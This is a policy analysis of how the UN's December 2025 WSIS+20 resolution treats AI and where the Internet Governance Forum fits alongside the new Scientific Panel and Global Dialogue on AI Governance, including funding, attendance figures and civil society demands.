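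In Shabbir's first example, the UN office in Geneva planned early in 2026 to save money by providing neither captions nor International Sign interpreters at two March meetings, one of the Human Rights Council and one of the UN committee on disability rights. Some of the committee's members need these services, and the committee called the decision discrimination. According to a joint civil society statement he cites, the UN restored the funding 20 days before the sessions were due to open, and only after public complaints and letters to senior officials.

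The Geneva case shows that the danger is real, but the IGF is funded differently. The host government normally pays the conference costs of the annual meeting, and the trust fund pays for much of the work during the rest of the year, so a cut to the UN's regular budget would not automatically remove captions in Nairobi. If the host did not pay for the captions, the secretariat would find it hard to argue that it lacked the money, unless the trust fund's balance has fallen sharply since the end of 2025. The secretariat does not appear to have publicly replied to Shabbir.

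## What does the outcome mean for AI governance?

The Internet Governance Forum will meet in Nairobi under a theme about AI, but governments gave it no task that mentions AI when they made it permanent. Most of what they agreed on AI in December 2025 concerns skills, computing power and access for developing countries. They left the harder questions about controlling the technology to a scientific panel and an annual conference, both of which the General Assembly had created that August.

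### Risks, jobs, energy and skills

Paragraph 13 is the broadest passage and does not mention AI by name. In it, governments recognise that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". They also recognise the need to identify and reduce these risks and to ensure human oversight.

In paragraph 34 of the outcome, member states expect AI, automation and robotics to change the labour market, perhaps displacing some jobs while creating others, and say they are determined that the technology should complement human labour. In paragraph 43, they express concern about the growing demand for energy and water, and list AI's rapid growth among the reasons digital technology affects the climate. Neither paragraph sets a target or assigns anyone a task.

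The UN General Assembly begins the AI section (paragraphs 84 to 87) by noting the Global Digital Compact's approach. In paragraph 85, it encourages international partnerships on training and on access to open models, open training data and computing power. Governments promise to build high-performance computing skills in developing countries, but through "existing" mechanisms, so there is no new fund.

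It makes some sense for a summit about connectivity to treat AI this way. At a UN session in July 2026, El Salvador's vice president said his government had given pupils laptops for online lessons. In mountainous areas with poor connections, some pupils played solitaire instead, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026).

The resolution has no rules specific to AI developers and no provision for testing models before release. It also does not mention loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Paragraph 71 comes closest to a duty on developers, but it is a request and covers all digital technology. In it, governments call on companies to respect human rights when they design, develop and evaluate new technologies, and to provide a remedy for abuses.

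This is partly because governments already had another place to discuss these subjects. The themes of the new conference on AI include safe and trustworthy systems, accountability and "robust human oversight", according to its United Nations web page. Still, anyone who wants the IGF to work on AI safety can cite little in the resolution beyond paragraph 13.

### What happened to paragraph 86

Only paragraph 86 in the AI section gives a named body a task with a deadline. That body, the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, brings together more than 50 UN organisations. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, a UN coordinating committee set it up in October 2020, and ITU and UNESCO provide its secretariat.

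Governments asked the group to work in four steps, consulting the agencies in charge of the summit's action lines:

1. Map the training and other capacity-building schemes on AI that UN bodies already run.
2. Identify potential gaps.
3. Address the gaps, including by setting up a fellowship for government officials and research programmes, with a particular focus on developing countries.
4. Report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026.

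The group did the mapping, and its UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue, cites paragraph 86 as the reason for its overview of training schemes and fellowships. The UN launched the hub in a plenary session of the Dialogue in July, according to an attendee's account from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). The same account counts 508 AI tools in use and describes the UN's AI work as spread across many bodies.

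The other steps are harder to confirm. The UN AI Resource Hub lists a funded fellowship that teaches public-sector staff to assess AI systems and plan public services that use them. This fits the description in paragraph 86, but the entry does not say when the fellowship began or whether the working group created it in response. Some of the other schemes are certainly older. For example, a project to train Mongolian police to investigate human trafficking started in July 2023. The hub also lists a fellowship for women diplomats and a six-month UNESCO programme for officials in Africa and small island states. It can help people find a course, but it does not identify the gaps between existing schemes.

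There is no sign of a separate written report, and none of the session titles in the Dialogue's programme, published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, mentions one. The working group did host the session on capacity-building, where Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme distinguished two divides: some countries lack access to computing power and skills, while in others AI is arriving through suppliers and public procurement faster than institutions can cope with it.

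Governments had not specified that the report should be a document, so the working group could argue that launching the hub was enough. On that generous reading, the group met the deadline, but there is no proof yet that the hub filled any gaps. The United States had dismissed the planned fellowship and research programmes as bureaucracy, so it will probably not object if they turn out to be mostly a catalogue.

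### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments promised two new AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the UN General Assembly established them in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference where all governments and other groups can discuss how to govern AI. It cannot make binding decisions, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains.

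The Panel's 40 independent experts wrote their first report in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. They presented it in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. One problem they identified, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), is a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Panel has therefore already taken up a subject that governments left out of resolution 80/173.

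The first Dialogue opened the same day and lasted two days. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to the United Nations (2026). On the first morning, the programme scheduled two hours for governments in the high-level plenary and one hour for other groups. Smaller discussions followed on AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safe and compatible approaches, and human rights. A government representative and someone from outside government were to co-chair each one.

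Most of the UN's members attended, though attendance figures differ. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

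António Guterres asked the meeting to concentrate on safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. The co-chairs found "emerging convergence" on four rather general points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
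- Poorer countries need investment, skills and access to technology.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two points are close to what governments had already accepted in December. Testing powerful models is not on the list, although safe AI was one of the meeting's themes and the Panel had just warned about safeguards. In September, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, described governments and companies as still divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

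The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. New co-chairs were already planning it in November, according to the centre's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Where the IGF fits in

Resolution 80/173 does not mention the IGF in its section on AI, or AI in its section on internet governance (paragraphs 88 to 103). The forum's case for discussing AI therefore depends on more general wording. In paragraph 96, governments recognise the forum as a place to discuss internet governance, "including emerging issues". In paragraph 102, they want more people from developing countries to join its discussions on internet governance and "emerging technologies". Few people would deny that AI is both an emerging issue and an emerging technology, so this wording is enough to justify putting it on the programme.

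The forum also reports its results to relevant UN bodies and processes under paragraph 100. These could include the Dialogue and the Panel, though governments named neither. Under paragraph 125, the forum contributes to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue will contribute to the same review, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, so the review should at least draw on both.

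The Dialogue could have been held alongside the IGF, since paragraph 87 provides for it to take place "on the margins" of existing UN meetings, and the IGF is one. The first Dialogue was instead held in Geneva the same week as the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, as IISD notes. No session title in the Dialogue's programme mentions the IGF, which seems to have had no formal part in it.

The IGF nevertheless does a good deal of work on AI. Its Policy Network on AI published reports in 2023 and 2024 and tries to bring in more views from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025). In 2025, the network looked for ways to contribute to international talks and held a session at the annual meeting in Norway on the forum's role in AI governance.

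That meeting also had a high-level session on AI and the future of work, and another in which judges and others with court experience discussed whether AI could replace the human element in proceedings. Close to 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff attended a separate track that covered AI regulation. In August 2025, the secretariat helped run a workshop in Kuala Lumpur where lawmakers mapped how AI might affect their constituencies and drew up action plans, according to the Internet Governance Forum's report on the year.

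The organisers of the Nairobi meeting chose the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". This careful wording uses AI to describe the age but keeps the internet as the thing to be governed, which is about as far as paragraphs 96 and 102 go. According to APC, the organisers expect more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries. APC plans to use the meeting to promote perspectives on AI from the Global South. AI will also be discussed outside the ordinary panels, in the new policy network on AI and the Internet Governance Lab.

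### How much of AI should the forum take on?

The IGF's secretariat has argued for a larger role. In Kuala Lumpur, it said that AI rules and norms need broad participation to be legitimate, and offered its network of national, regional and youth forums as a way to get it. This is probably the forum's best argument, because the Dialogue has no comparable local network. Location matters too, because the IGF moves every year while AI governance talks are concentrated in Geneva. Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi raised this issue, according to eTrade for all.

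Moving the forum between countries does not guarantee balanced attendance, however. According to Internet Governance Forum figures, 10 per cent of participants in Norway came from Africa and 63 per cent from the UN's group of Western states. When Ethiopia hosted the forum in 2022, the African share was 44 per cent. Nairobi should therefore be a better place than most to hear from Africans about AI, but attendance depends so much on the host country that no single meeting gives a reliable picture of world opinion.

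Civil society groups want to connect the forum with the Dialogue. Five coalitions assessed the July meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. But they found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice, that attention to human rights varied between sessions, and that governments and other groups had few chances to talk directly. They asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

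The coalitions also wanted far more substance than the co-chairs' four points. They called for governments to ban or suspend uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, such as mass biometric surveillance and systems that worsen chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They also wanted binding standards of public accountability, and assessments of environmental and human rights risks before harm occurs. Governments had agreed to nothing close to this in resolution 80/173, and the forum could not adopt such measures because it cannot negotiate.

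They noted that the Nairobi meeting falls midway between the two Dialogues, and urged the new co-chairs to attend, consult participants and use what they hear to draw up the agenda for New York. This seems the most practical proposal in the debate, because it needs no new mandate and people at the IGF would know who was receiving their views.

Others are less critical of the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity as chances for international cooperation shrink. APC gave a keynote in the segment for governments, so civil society also spoke outside its own hour. At the WSIS Forum the same week, APC programme manager Pavitra Ramanujam argued that gender should be part of every digital governance process, according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026).

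The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a UN road map for AI governance that would be based on the Dialogue and include the evaluation of the most advanced models. The IGF could still take part, but as one contributor among many. Research ICT Africa compares the Dialogue's power to set an agenda with the IGF's. If the comparison holds, governments now have less reason to bring AI to the IGF, because the Dialogue gives them a similar forum for it.

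Before the December decision, the European University Institute saw the Compact, the Secretary-General's AI advisory body and the summit framework as competing, and wanted DESA to combine their principles in the WSIS+20 text. Governments instead kept the tracks separate and added cross-references between them. A later proposal from the Geneva meeting for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" would link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines. Chatham House thinks this could strengthen countries' collective position but not counter the technological dominance of the United States and China.

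Another worry is that AI will crowd out older internet questions. This worry has no prominent advocate, but the IGF's work between meetings offers some evidence for it. In 2025, the IGF's four supported activities covered meaningful access, AI, cybersecurity and internet fragmentation, which is the splitting of the internet into parts that do not work together. In 2026, AI kept its place, but fragmentation no longer had its own network. The new network on open digital infrastructure may take up some of the subject.

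The annual meeting has hundreds of sessions, so it can add a panel on AI without dropping one on domain names. ICANN's plans for Nairobi still centre on multilingual access, new domain endings and who takes part in internet governance, according to CircleID. But there are so few supported networks that each new subject has to replace an old one.
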